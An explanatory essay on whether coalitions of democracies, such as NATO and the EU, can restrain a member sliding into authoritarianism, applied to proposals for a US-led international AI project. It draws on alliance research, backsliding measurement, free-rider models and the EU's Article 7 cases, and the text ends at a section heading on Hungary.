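# Do alliances of democracies restrain a member that turns authoritarian?

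## What exactly is claimed about a coalition of democracies and its leader?

Alliances of democracies are groups of states that cooperate on defence, trade or law and expect one another to hold free elections and respect civil liberties. The two best known are NATO, the military alliance of North American and European states, and the European Union (EU). Both have had members whose governments turned authoritarian or moved that way, and political scientists have long studied how the other members responded. This research became relevant to AI policy from 2023 on, when several AI researchers and company heads proposed that a group of democracies, usually led by the United States, should jointly develop, fund or control the most advanced AI systems. Some advocates of such an AI coalition count on the partners to keep the leading country from becoming authoritarian.

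In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill, of the research organisation Forethought, argues that several democracies, including the United States, should sponsor and oversee a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. He argues that a coalition is "less likely to become authoritarian than a single democratic country", because its members will probably insist on checks and balances. He gives two reasons: each country will fear that the others might disempower it, and few leaders of democracies want authoritarian rule, so the median leader in a group is much less likely to want it than one leader picked at random.

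### How strong are the two reasons?

The argument about the median leader is about probability. If, to use an invented number, one democratic leader in ten would like to rule without limits, a country that acts alone has a 10 per cent chance of having such a leader. MacAskill proposes a coalition with nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If the nine have equal votes, such leaders could control the coalition only if they led five of the countries at the same time, and the chance of that is about 0.09 per cent. Even if one leader in five would like to rule without limits, the coalition's risk is only about 2 per cent.

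The calculation assumes that members have equal votes and that their leaders go bad independently of one another. MacAskill's plan gives the United States 52 per cent of the votes, so it alone decides any question settled by simple majority, and on those questions the other members' votes offer no protection against a bad American leader. Independence is also doubtful. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), an institute at the University of Gothenburg, scores countries' democracy each year. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 countries that were moving towards autocracy in 2025, up from 12 in 2005. Two of MacAskill's nine founders, the United States and the United Kingdom, are among the 44. If backsliding comes in waves, five bad leaders out of nine are more likely than the calculation implies, and if the nine always moved together, the coalition would add no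 protection.

The argument from fear is plausible as an account of the bargain that the founders strike, since a country that joins a project much stronger than itself has every reason to ask for guarantees. But partners who fear that Washington will use AI to dominate them will ask for protection against that, and they may not ask for anything on behalf of American judges, journalists or voters. A government can leave its allies alone while it dismantles the courts at home. Some guarantees would protect both allies and Americans. In MacAskill's draft treaty, a two-thirds majority would set limits on the values that developers give the AI, and those limits should keep it from being loyal to any single country or person. Such an AI would be less useful to a president against both foreigners and domestic opponents.

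Wanting a check does not guarantee one, so MacAskill suggests that the other democracies form a bloc before they negotiate with the United States, so that they have more bargaining power and can be a more meaningful check.

He makes two claims. He thinks the coalition as a body is unlikely to become authoritarian. He also writes that most of the benefit comes from a project that has a monopoly on AGI and that "curtails the ability of the front-running country to slide into a dictatorship". The first claim could be true and the second false, since a joint board could follow all its procedures while its largest member jailed reporters. The history of the EU and NATO bears mainly on the second claim.

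MacAskill calls his support for an international project tentative, and he describes the note as closer to work in progress, on a line of research he does not plan to continue. One of his main worries is that the project would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. His case for a check on power is strongest when the alternative is a project that the American government runs alone. In that comparison, even a weak restraint counts in the coalition's favour. Showing that partners would reliably stop a slide into authoritarianism takes much more evidence.

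### Which proposals promise a check on the leader?

One of the other prominent proposals also promises protection against a fallen democracy, but through a different mechanism. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, warned that all of humanity could be in danger if one democracy controlled the most advanced AI and political upheaval then crippled its institutions. He proposed a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies. Governments would provide most of the money but would not run the laboratories, and the laboratories' rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance. The laboratories would share their discoveries with one another and keep much of the work secret from outsiders. If one of the democracies fell, the rest would have "comparable AI power to maintain a balance".

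Bengio expects the partners to restrain a member that turns authoritarian by matching its power, not by outvoting or persuading it. This avoids the problem of how to discipline a strong ally, but it requires the members to be roughly equal before anything goes wrong. MacAskill's plan assumes instead that the United States dominates AI and will join only if it keeps most of the control. Bengio's laboratories would have to create that equality before they could offer the protection that depends on it.

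In July 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI (not the V-Dem author), called for a "U.S.-led global coalition" in an interview with Axios (2024) and an article in the Washington Post. His argument concerned only the contest with autocracies over AI. Fortune (2024) reported that he described a choice between AI shaped by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* lists his four requests: stronger security at American firms, more data centres and power plants, rules on exports and foreign investment, and global standards for AI, perhaps with the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. Only the standards could bind the United States itself, and they concern safety. Altman worried that China or Russia might take the lead and use it to spy and attack, but he offered no safeguard against an American government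 that did the same.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes that democracies share chips and chip-making equipment, deny both to adversaries, defend each other and make membership steadily more attractive. Members would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for their own citizens. The safeguards he has in mind are a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, an off switch controlled by judges or a legal review panel, and an end to the government's freedom to buy up personal data for mass analysis. These conditions bear directly on backsliding, but he describes no procedure for finding a member in breach of them and no penalty, and each nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs".

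The real restraint in Amodei's scheme is therefore domestic law. In a January 2026 essay, reported by The Decoder, he had already called for new civil-liberties legislation in the United States and perhaps a constitutional amendment. Such laws may well be worth having, but they depend on courts and legislatures, the institutions that a backsliding government attacks.

Amodei's later statements are about slowing AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt by democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation to the same end and repeats that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. None of the three steps would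 give allied governments a say in how another member governs itself.

Policy institutes and companies mostly make the same kind of argument as Altman. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* that the purpose of working with allies is to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre on security and technology, call America's alliances a proven asset against China and Russia. They report that 80 per cent of the officials they surveyed in more than a dozen allied and partner countries said their country considered the United States a reliable partner on AI. Anthropic holds that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI.

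The idea has reached heads of government. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that, at a closed lunch during the G7 summit in June 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape the rules for AI, and Altman called for an international forum for testing. Nobody made a binding commitment.

Critics have focused on the countries a coalition would exclude. Replying to Amodei, Ryan (2026) argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that an AI-designed pathogen would not stop at the coalition's borders, that inspectors need to see what happens in rival states, and that the excluded countries would have had no part in writing the rules. Ryan does not consider what happens if the coalition's leader stops being a democracy.

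### Terms

Writers on alliances and democracy use the basic words loosely. They have these meanings here:

- Democratic backsliding is the weakening of elections, courts, the legislature, the media or civil liberties by a government that first came to power legally. Viktor Orbán's party won Hungary's election of 2010 and then used its two-thirds majority in parliament to replace the constitution.
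- A dominant member is one whose partners depend on it, for security, money or technology, more than it depends on them. The United States has that position in NATO.
- A sanction is a cost that partners impose because of backsliding, such as lost votes, lost money, expulsion or an end to cooperation. In December 2022 EU governments froze about €6.3 billion of Hungary's funding over failings in the rule of law.
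- To accommodate a member is to continue cooperation as before, with or without verbal criticism. After the failed coup of 2016 Turkey's government dismissed thousands of judges and prosecutors, and its NATO allies voiced concern and kept Turkey in the alliance on the same terms.
- To enable a government is to give it money, arms, legitimacy or political cover that helps it stay in power. The United States went on sending military aid to Ferdinand Marcos, the elected president of the Philippines, after he declared martial law in 1972.

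Accommodating a member is hard to distinguish from enabling it when the cooperation consists of money or weapons, because an ally that carries on as before may be funding the member's police. The definition of backsliding excludes military coups, such as the one in Greece in 1967, but the way allies treated a junta is still evidence of what they will tolerate.

A partner's leverage is what it can credibly take away, measured by what the target would lose. A dominant member's partners have less leverage over it than it has over them, which is the main difficulty in applying the historical record to AI. Hungary and Turkey are each weaker than the rest of their alliances combined, but the proposals for an AI coalition concern the United States, on which most of the other members would depend.

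### How do researchers measure backsliding?

The most widely used scores come from V-Dem. According to Nord and colleagues, more than 4,200 scholars and other experts contribute to them, and the data cover over 600 attributes of democracy in 202 countries and territories from 1789 to 2025. Some attributes are factual, such as whether a country held an election. Many others require judgement, such as how far the government respects the high court's rulings. For these, several experts on a country rate each year on a fixed scale, and a statistical model combines their ratings and adjusts for some experts being stricter than others.

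V-Dem then condenses the answers into indices that run from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index covers the quality of elections, individual rights, and freedom of expression, the media and association. A second component covers checks on the executive by the legislature and the courts, the rule of law and civil liberties. The Liberal Democracy Index, on which the yearly report mostly relies, combines the two. V-Dem also sorts countries into four types, from closed autocracy to liberal democracy. One of the four, electoral autocracy, holds multiparty elections that are not free and fair enough to count as democratic.

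Each year the institute recruits more experts and recalculates the whole dataset, so a country's score for 2015 may change from one edition to the next. Comparing years within a single edition is safest.

The size of the worldwide decline in democracy depends on how countries are weighted. If every country counts equally, the Liberal Democracy Index has fallen by 10 per cent from its 2012 peak of 0.41, to about its 1995 level. Weighted by population, it has fallen by 30 per cent from its 2003 peak. Weighted by economic output, it has fallen by over 36 per cent from its 2000 peak of 0.60. The decline has therefore been steeper in countries with large populations and economies, and large rich countries are the natural candidates to lead an AI coalition.

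*Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), by the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng, found little sign of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade. It used indicators that require little judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections and what share of the vote they win. Little and Meng suggested that expert ratings may show a decline partly because experts who constantly read that democracy is in retreat judge the same conduct more harshly than they would have ten years earlier. They could not rule out that governments now erode democracy in ways that only judgement can detect, but they thought the existing evidence did not justify that conclusion.

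Carl Henrik Knutsen and other members of the V-Dem project replied that election results capture only part of what democracy means, and that they found little evidence that experts had become harsher over time. Michael Miller, another political scientist, objected that Little and Meng's indicators perform poorly within democracies, which is where backsliding happens. This objection is serious because a government that has taken over the broadcasters and the courts may win the next election with much the same vote as the last, and election results would not show the change.

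The dispute is mostly about global averages. It weakens claims about single countries less, because anyone can compare a country's score with the laws passed, the judges dismissed and the newspapers closed there. But it would matter a great deal to a coalition that tied membership to a democracy score, because an accused government would say that the raters were biased and could cite respectable scholars in support.

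### What could it mean to restrain a leader?

Restraint means that partners cause a member to abandon, limit or reverse something it would otherwise have done. It is hard to observe because it depends on what the member would have done without its partners' influence, and the term covers at least four different results.

Partners might prevent a slide into authoritarianism by deterring a leader from starting it. MacAskill's remark about the front-running country most naturally suggests this effect, which is the hardest to find in the record because a slide that was deterred looks the same as one that nobody intended. Partners might slow the slide, so that a government takes five years to do what it could have done in one, and the opposition has time to win an election while elections still count. They might also help reverse it by supporting a new government that wants to restore the courts.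 In all of these cases, the partners change what happens inside the member country.

Finally, the allies might deny the leader the use of the shared asset. A president could capture the courts and the press and still be unable to run the coalition's best AI, because the allies hold part of what it needs to work. MacAskill's plan includes technical safeguards for this purpose, such as kill switches and encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) split among the founders. His draft treaty, however, contains no test of whether a member is still a democracy. Even if a coalition failed to prevent, slow or reverse a member's slide into authoritarianism, it could still keep the new regime from using the strongest AI against its citizens or neighbours.

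Shutting the leader out of the shared AI restrains it only under certain conditions. The shared system has to be the only one of its kind, since a regime with an equally good AI would lose little. MacAskill would have members ban frontier training outside the project. His reasons are to give the developers room to slow down, hold back dangerous uses and protect the model weights, but the ban would also make shutting the leader out more effective. The partners also have to act before the leader has a complete copy. Bengio's network would deny the leader a monopoly but not the AI itself, since the fallen country would keep its laboratory and everything the others had shared with it. Finally, some government has to be willing to shut out a country that may also be guaranteeing its defence.

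## When is it worth an ally's while to restrain another?

Whether a government will shut out an ally that protects it depends on what it expects to gain and lose. Political scientists have studied this choice mostly in disputes where one ally wants to fight and another wants to prevent it. Jeremy Pressman's *Warring Friends* defines "alliance restraint" as a diplomatic effort by one ally to stop another from starting or continuing a military policy, such as an invasion, an arms sale or a nuclear weapons programme. Pressman counts the effort as a success if the other ally drops the policy, changes it or accepts a substitute. The restraining ally may threaten to withhold money or support, but it never threatens to use force.

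Pressman argues that neither of the two common views about who wins such disputes fits the record of relations between Britain and the United States in the 1950s and between the United States and Israel from the 1960s to 1991. One view is that the strongest ally gets its way, and the other is that shared norms and joint institutions often let weak allies prevail.

| Years | Ally that objected | Policy it objected to | Result |
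|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | United States | British intervention in Iran | Britain did not intervene |
| 1954 | Britain | American intervention in Indochina | The United States did not intervene |
| 1954–55 | Britain | American commitments to Taiwan | The United States made them |
| 1956 | United States | British intervention at Suez | Britain invaded, then withdrew |
| Early 1960s | United States | Israel's nuclear programme | Israel continued it |
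| 1967 | United States | Israeli war with Arab states | Israel went to war |
| 1973 | United States | An Israeli pre-emptive attack | Israel did not attack first |
| 1977 | United States | A small Israeli operation in Lebanon | Israel gave way |
| 1982 | United States | Israeli invasion of Lebanon | Israel invaded |
| 1991 | United States | Israeli retaliation against Iraq | Israel held back |

The United States was the stronger ally in all ten disputes. It objected to its ally's policy in eight of them and prevented the policy outright in only four. Pressman argues that this is because a strong ally has to mobilise its power, by attaching rewards and penalties to its advice, but often relies on persuasion alone. In 1991 American officials feared that Israeli retaliation would break up the coalition fighting Iraq. They offered inducements and threatened penalties, and Israel stayed out.

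He finds that a strong ally mobilises its power when it knows what the weaker one is planning, its leaders agree with one another, and doing so serves its highest security objectives. It may also have to use its power to create an alternative to the policy it wants to block. In his earlier doctoral thesis, *Leashes or lemmings?* (2002), he explained the disputes over Iran, Indochina and Suez by a combination of capabilities, interests and communication, and concluded that this combination explained them better than power, alliance norms or public opinion.

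Ten disputes in two relationships are weak evidence for a general theory. The list also leaves out cases in which an ally disliked a policy but kept quiet, so the share of successes overstates how often alliance membership holds back a reckless government.

A weaker ally once restrained the United States. In 1954 France asked for American forces to relieve its besieged garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Indochina. The United States would intervene only if Britain joined, so Britain's refusal kept it out, and the garrison fell. In 2003 France, Germany, Saudi Arabia and Turkey tried to stop the invasion of Iraq, but the United States was prepared to invade over their objections, and it did.

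According to Pressman, the same conditions determine when a strong ally mobilises its power to restrain others and when it does so to ignore them. He applies this only to military policy, but a leader who is dismantling checks on his power at home would seem to meet the conditions easily. Such a leader can dismiss officials who disagree, his partners' objections are no secret, and he is likely to treat his own hold on office as a matter of national security.

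### Conceding in order to keep an ally

An ally can be persuaded without an explicit threat if it values the alliance enough. Songying Fang, Jesse Johnson and Brett Ashley Leeds (2014) set out this idea in *To Concede or to Resist?*, using a game-theoretic model of a crisis. A challenger makes a demand on a target, and the target's ally advises it to settle or stand firm. The target then chooses, knowing that if it resists against its ally's advice, it may have to fight alone and may damage the alliance for the future.

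In simplified form, the target compares what it expects to gain by resisting with the value of the alliance multiplied by the added risk of losing it. If, to use invented numbers, the alliance is worth 10 to the target and defying the ally raises the risk of losing it from 10 to 40 per cent, defiance brings an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3. The target should therefore settle whenever it expects to gain less than 3 by resisting. An ally can make its promised help depend on good behaviour, which runs against the common worry that alliances make their members more stubborn.

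Fang, Johnson and Leeds tested the prediction statistically on past disputes between states and found that, as predicted, targets with more valuable alliances were more willing to settle. The test is indirect because allies give most of their advice in private. Dispute records can show that states with valuable allies settled more often, but not what those allies told them. States with powerful protectors may also differ in other ways that make them readier to compromise.

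A dominant member is harder to restrain because the alliance is worth less to it than to its partners, and their threats to leave are less credible since they would lose their main protector. If the alliance is worth 2 to the dominant member and defiance raises the risk of losing it by only 5 percentage points, the expected loss from defiance is 0.1, and almost any ambition is worth more than that.

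### Why did the United States punish its allies over Suez?

The Suez crisis is the best-documented case of an alliance leader coercing its closest partners. After Egypt nationalised the canal in 1956, Britain and France planned with Israel to retake it by force. They knew that the United States was opposed and that Britain depended on American help to support the pound and secure oil, but they hid their plans and invaded anyway. American financial pressure then made them withdraw. Scholars disagree about why the United States did this.

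In Pressman's account, this was a stronger ally mobilising its power, and deception is one of the things that can keep it from doing so in time. The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen instead sees deception as the reason the United States used coercion. In *Collective Identity in a Democratic Community* (1996), he points out that no supreme American interest was at stake and that Washington could have just condemned the invasion at the United Nations. He argues that President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, went further because close allies had deceived them and they no longer felt bound by the rules of the alliance. As evidence, he cites how quickly the allies reconciled. By 7 November Eisenhower was calling the affair a "family spat", and in 1958 Congress allowed the government to share nuclear information with Britain, which London had wanted all decade.

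The documents clearly show that Eisenhower felt betrayed. They cannot show what he would have done about an invasion announced in advance, though he had opposed the use of force from the beginning.

James Kwoun's dissertation *Friends Against Friends* (2025) offers a third explanation, based on the Suez crisis and the dispute over Iraq in 2002 and 2003. Kwoun asks why governments publicly oppose their closest allies even when the adversary is weak and they are trying to strengthen the alliance. He argues that they do so when the crisis becomes linked to a separate issue that already divided the allies, because they fear the precedent the ally's conduct would set for that issue.

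If allies punish mainly deception, a backsliding government that openly dismisses its judges gives them little cause to act. If Kwoun is right, partners will act when they expect the damage to spread to their own affairs, for instance because they have to recognise that country's court rulings. Neither explanation gives partners a reason to act simply because people in another member country are losing their freedom.

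### Can weaker allies restrain the strongest one?

A serious body of work on weak allies' influence in Washington began with Robert Keohane's *The Big Influence of Small Allies* (1971). Keohane described small allies negotiating with the American government as a whole while also dealing separately with parts of it, such as armed services that wanted bases, and courting American public opinion and interest groups. Fifty years later, William James's *Influencing the United States* revised the list from the allies' point of view, sorting their tactics into bargaining, lobbying (direct, indirect or through a diaspora), and political and institutional bonding.

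Jeremy Shapiro, in *America's Ally Problem*, argues that weaker allies can ignore American demands and keep American support because they lobby effectively, and because the United States wants to lead and worries about its credibility. *Arms for influence?* (2023) similarly argues that weapons sales did not give the United States leverage over the buyers, and that they gave the buyers ways to influence the United States, mostly through rhetorical and symbolic moves.

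Much of this evidence is about weak allies escaping control or extracting resources. A country that obtains weapons while ignoring its patron's wishes has protected its own freedom of action, but it has not changed what the patron does elsewhere, let alone how the patron governs itself. A weak member whose government is backsliding can also use the same tactics, lobbying, appealing to loyalty and offering bases to avoid a sanction.

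The best evidence that weaker allies have changed an alliance leader's decisions is in Risse-Kappen (1995), *Cooperation among Democracies*, a study of the Korean War, the nuclear test ban negotiations from 1958 to 1963, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The United States was economically and militarily supreme in the alliance throughout these years. Risse-Kappen traces European influence to three mechanisms: a norm that allies consult one another in good time, governments citing domestic pressures when they bargained, and coalitions between officials and private groups across borders. He argues that consultation during the Korean War helped keep the United States from extending the war into China and from using nuclear weapons. In the test ban talks, the British pushed the Americans towards an agreement.

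The Cuban crisis is a harder test, because American leaders believed their country's survival was at stake. They did not consult the main allies in the first week. In the second, President Kennedy spoke by phone almost daily with the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, who urged him not to rush, asked whether a deal was possible and advised strongly against invading Cuba. The British also got American forces in Europe exempted from the general alert. Risse-Kappen concedes that it is unclear whether Macmillan's proposals made a crucial difference, since Kennedy already leaned the same way.

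Risse-Kappen's larger claim is that American leaders thought of the allies as part of the "we" for whom they were deciding. Kennedy worried constantly that the Soviet Union would respond to an attack on Cuba by seizing West Berlin, and this was one reason he chose a naval blockade. A sceptic would say that a Cold War superpower naturally cared about its reputation with useful allies. Risse-Kappen replies that the same leaders did not worry about their reputation in the Organization of American States, an American-led alliance more directly involved in the crisis. The comparison helps his case, though Latin American countries also mattered less to the balance with the Soviet Union.

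In *After Victory* (2000), the political scientist John Ikenberry offers a reason why a strong state would let itself be restrained. He argues that a state that wins a major war can dominate the others, abandon them, or turn its temporary advantage into an order that they accept. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, so the leader wins them over by joining institutions that limit its own power. In return, they commit themselves to an arrangement that favours the leader and may outlast its supremacy. These institutions "limit the returns to power", much as a constitution limits what a party can do after it wins one election.

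Ikenberry compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. Britain's attempt at a general security guarantee in 1815 failed mainly because most of the states involved were not democracies and could not make binding commitments. In 1919 an agreement was within reach, and he blames its failure largely on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and on poor use of American power. In 1945 the United States was far stronger than its allies, and all the main parties were democracies. The result was NATO and a dense set of economic and security institutions, most of which outlasted the Soviet threat that had helped hold them together.

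He acknowledges that the leader binds itself less tightly than it binds the others. The United States, he writes, tried to lock other states in while leaving itself "as unencumbered as possible". Pressman is even more sceptical about institutions, and sees them mainly as tools that give a strong ally more information and more ways to reward and punish. The two positions are partly compatible, because an institution can restrain a leader that wants to reassure its allies and also serve one that wants to coerce them. Its effect then depends on who leads the strongest country, which is what worries the partners of a backsliding member.

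Both defences of weak-ally influence also assume that the leader is a democracy. Risse-Kappen expects democracies to consult one another because they carry their domestic norms of compromise into their alliances, though he adds that they can unlearn those norms. Ikenberry holds that the open American political system reassured allies because it let them see how Washington made decisions and gave them chances to be heard. A government that takes control of the legislature, the civil service and the press closes those channels. Allies would therefore lose influence over the leader as it became more authoritarian, unless they had already obtained commitments that did not depend on its goodwill.

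Pressman finds that states sometimes form an alliance expressly to restrain their new ally. Risse-Kappen recounts that France accepted the creation of a West German state after the Second World War in exchange for an American commitment to protect it against both the Soviet Union and Germany. Partners that joined an AI coalition to restrain the United States would have a similar purpose. But West Germany was defeated, occupied and much weaker than its allies combined, so it could hardly refuse their terms.

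### Restraining a war and restraining a government

Nearly all of this research is about foreign policy. Pressman's definition covers only military policies, and Risse-Kappen's cases are two military crises and an arms-control negotiation. Allies have a harder time influencing how a member governs at home, for three reasons.

Allies usually have more at stake when a member risks war than when it turns authoritarian. An American attack on China in 1951 or on Cuba in 1962 might have brought Soviet forces into Western Europe, so the Europeans had good reason to object. When a government takes over its courts, most of the harm falls on its own citizens. Its allies may suffer later if it becomes aggressive or stops honouring its agreements, but because that harm is uncertain, they have less reason to confront the government now.

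Leaders also need allies more for war than for repression. The United States wanted British participation in Indochina in 1954, so Britain could stop the intervention by refusing. A president needs no foreign troops, bases or votes to dismiss a prosecutor or close a broadcaster, so allies cannot stop such acts by refusing to take part, unless they share control of an AI system that the president wants to use at home.

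States accept that allies will argue about joint military policy, and NATO's founding treaty commits its members to consult, but few governments accept that allies may tell them how to appoint judges. The EU is a partial exception because its members have agreed to common standards for democracy and the rule of law. Foreign criticism can also help a backsliding leader at home if he can present his opponents as agents of the country that criticised him.

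### Why may every partner wait for the others?

Even partners that care about democracy in another member country may do nothing, because each of them bears the cost of a sanction and all of them share the benefit. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose a partner joins a sanction only if

(the rise in the chance of success due to its joining) × (its benefit from success) > its cost, including retaliation.

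The first example is a weak target, such as Hungary in the EU. If one partner joins the effort to restrain it, the chance that it restores its courts rises by 10 percentage points. The partner gains 2 if the courts are restored and loses 0.1 by joining. Its expected gain from joining is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which is more than the 0.1 it loses, so it joins.

A dominant target might have eight partners, as the United States would in MacAskill's nine-member coalition. Success is worth more to each partner, say 6, because a dominant member's politics affect everyone. But one partner's participation raises the chance of success by only 5 percentage points. Each partner also loses much more by joining, because it loses 0.1 from the sanction itself, as before, and another 1.0 from the target's retaliation, perhaps through tariffs or weaker defence guarantees. The expected benefit of joining is 0.05 ×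 6 = 0.3, which is less than the total loss of 1.1, so each partner stays out.

If all eight joined, the chance of success would rise by 8 × 0.05 = 0.4. Each partner would gain 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, give up 1.1, and come out 1.3 ahead. Even so, joint action would not happen by itself. If the other seven have joined, the eighth can join and come out 1.3 ahead, or stay out and gain 0.35 × 6 = 2.1 without giving up anything. Staying out is better, and every other partner can make the same calculation. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

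Joining is more attractive when governments deal with one another for decades, because they can punish a free rider later, in some other negotiation. The target may also be unable to retaliate against everyone at full strength. If it can inflict a total of only 1.0, spread evenly over those who join, the first partner to act alone still loses 1.1. The difficulty is then getting the first five partners to join. The sixth loses only 0.1 + 1/6, or about 0.27, which is less than its expected benefit of 0.3, so it joins, and so do the seventh and eighth.

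A rule could also remove the temptation to free-ride by making the sanction work only if all eight partners act. The chance of success is then 0.4 with all eight and zero with seven. If the other seven are ready to act, the eighth joins because its expected benefit of 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 exceeds its cost of 1.1. The partners might still all hold back because they doubt one another, so they should agree that the sanction takes effect, and imposes costs, only once all eight have signed.

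But if every partner is decisive, any one of them can stop the sanction. Each expects to gain 1.3, so the target only has to offer one partner something worth slightly more than that, such as an exemption from tariffs or better access to chips. That deal would destroy a joint gain of 8 × 1.3 = 10.4. The other seven would together lose 9.1 and could in principle outbid the target, but they would face a new free-rider problem over who pays, and the target could then turn to another partner. A partner could even threaten to withdraw just to be paid for staying.

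Any government that values success at less than 2.75 will refuse even without a bribe, because 0.4 times that value is less than its cost of 1.1. A government that sympathises with the backsliding leader may not value success at all, and under a unanimity rule it can protect him without losing anything.

The partners could instead agree that if six of the eight vote to act, all eight must. A partner that lost the vote could not avoid the burden by staying out, and the target would have to win over three governments instead of one to block action. The eight could adopt this rule without the dominant member's consent, perhaps in the bloc that MacAskill wants them to form before they negotiate with the United States. Each would have to accept that the others could commit it to a quarrel with the country that defends it.

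## Why has the EU's Article 7 never led to a sanction?

Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union allows the other members to suspend the voting rights of a country that breaches the Union's values, which include democracy, the rule of law and human rights. Suspension is the heaviest penalty they have, because the treaties give them no power to expel a country. EU institutions have started the procedure twice, against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018. The conditions for restraint were favourable, since both countries are much weaker than the other members combined and received large sums of EU money. Yet Genovese (2026), in *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary*, reports that neither case reached sanctions. The member governments did not even hold the vote on a formal warning.

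### What votes does Article 7 require?

Four institutions take part in the process: the European Commission, which is the EU's executive; the European Parliament, which voters elect directly; the Council, where ministers from the national governments meet; and the European Council, where presidents and prime ministers meet. Article 7 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* provides for three decisions. The thresholds below are for 27 members, one of them accused.

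| Decision | Who can propose it | Who decides | Votes needed from the other 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning: a "clear risk of a serious breach" | A third of the members, the Parliament or the Commission | Council | 21 (four-fifths) |
| Finding of a "serious and persistent breach" | A third of the members or the Commission | European Council | No vote against |
| Suspension of rights | Not specified | Council | 19 (72 per cent), with 65 per cent of the population |

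The Parliament must also consent to the warning and to the finding of a breach, by two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all its members.

A warning carries no penalty. Before voting on one, ministers must hear the accused government and may send it recommendations. Six governments can block a warning by voting no or abstaining, because the threshold is a share of member states rather than of votes cast.

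Under Article 354 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), by contrast, abstentions do not prevent the finding of a breach. A prime minister who dislikes the finding can therefore let it pass by abstaining, but a single vote against is enough to stop it.

Suspension is easier once the heads of government have found a breach, because it then takes a majority of 72 per cent of the other states with 65 per cent of their population, according to the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2025). The Council chooses which rights to suspend and has to consider the effect on people and companies. The suspended country must still obey EU law, including laws that the others pass without it.

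The warning and the sanctions are legally separate, so the members could sanction a country without first warning it. The Treaty of Amsterdam, in force from 1999, provided only for finding a breach and suspending a member's rights. The Treaty of Nice added the warning in 2003, after an unhappy experience with Austria.

### How could two accused states protect each other?

Article 354 bars the accused state from voting and excludes it from the count of members used to calculate the one-third and four-fifths thresholds. If it could vote, the unanimity rule would let it veto its own punishment.

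Only "the Member State in question" is excluded from voting, so Poland and Hungary could each vote in the European Council on a case against the other. From 2015 to 2023 the governments of both countries were dismantling checks on their power, and each had good reason to expect the other's help. Orbán said in January 2016, almost two years before the Polish case opened, that Hungary would never support sanctions against Poland.

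Kim Lane Scheppele, an American scholar of constitutional law, suggested that the EU proceed against Hungary and Poland at the same time and bar each from voting on the other's case. The wording of Article 354 does not clearly allow this. An accused government could have challenged the vote before the Court of Justice, which can review whether the EU institutions followed the procedure.

Excluding both Poland and Hungary from the vote might not have been enough to allow sanctions. Poland stopped being a likely protector of Hungary when Donald Tusk became prime minister in December 2023, but Robert Fico had returned to power in Slovakia two months earlier. In January 2024, Fico promised in Budapest to oppose any punishment of Hungary. A backsliding government needs only one protector among the other 26 governments, so it will often be able to replace one it loses.

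The European Parliament has proposed treaty changes that would reform Article 7, which Jankovsky discusses in a blog post for the Prague institute Europeum. Every member state must ratify a treaty change, so a government that expected to face the reformed procedure could block the reform.

### The case against Poland

The Law and Justice party (PiS) won Poland's presidency and parliament in 2015. It refused to seat judges whom the previous parliament had elected to the constitutional court, and later gave parliament control over most appointments to the council that nominates judges. The Commission opened a formal dialogue with the government in January 2016. The dialogue produced no result, and on 20 December 2017 the Commission asked the Council to find a clear risk of a serious breach.

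Ministers held several hearings over the next six years but never voted. The Polish government did reverse one important measure in late 2018, when it reinstated Supreme Court judges it had forced to retire early. It did so after an order from the Court of Justice in a separate lawsuit, so the reversal is poor evidence that Article 7 influenced the government.

PiS lost its majority in October 2023, and Tusk formed a government that promised to restore the courts. The European Commission's *Withdrawal of the reasoned proposal under Article 7(1) TEU procedure concerning Poland* (2024) reports that on 6 May 2024 the Commission told the Council and the Parliament that it no longer saw a clear risk of a serious breach of the rule of law. Ministers discussed this assessment on 21 May, and the Commission withdrew the proposal on 29 May.

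Niels Kirst, a legal scholar at Dublin City University, attributes the closure more to political change inside Poland than to the success of the procedure. Kirst also points out that Tusk and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, both belong to the European People's Party (EPP). Human Rights Watch's *European Commission Prematurely Ends Rule of Law Scrutiny of Poland* (2024) objects that the Commission relied mainly on commitments. Few of the promised measures were in place, and the new government's dismissals of judges and journalists raised doubts about due process.

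A country whose courts are safe only while the right party governs still has the weakness that the Article 7 case was about, even though the Commission could argue that the legal test concerns risk and that a government's intentions are evidence about it. In Poland, President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, could veto legislation to repair the courts until his term ended in August 2025.

### The case against Hungary

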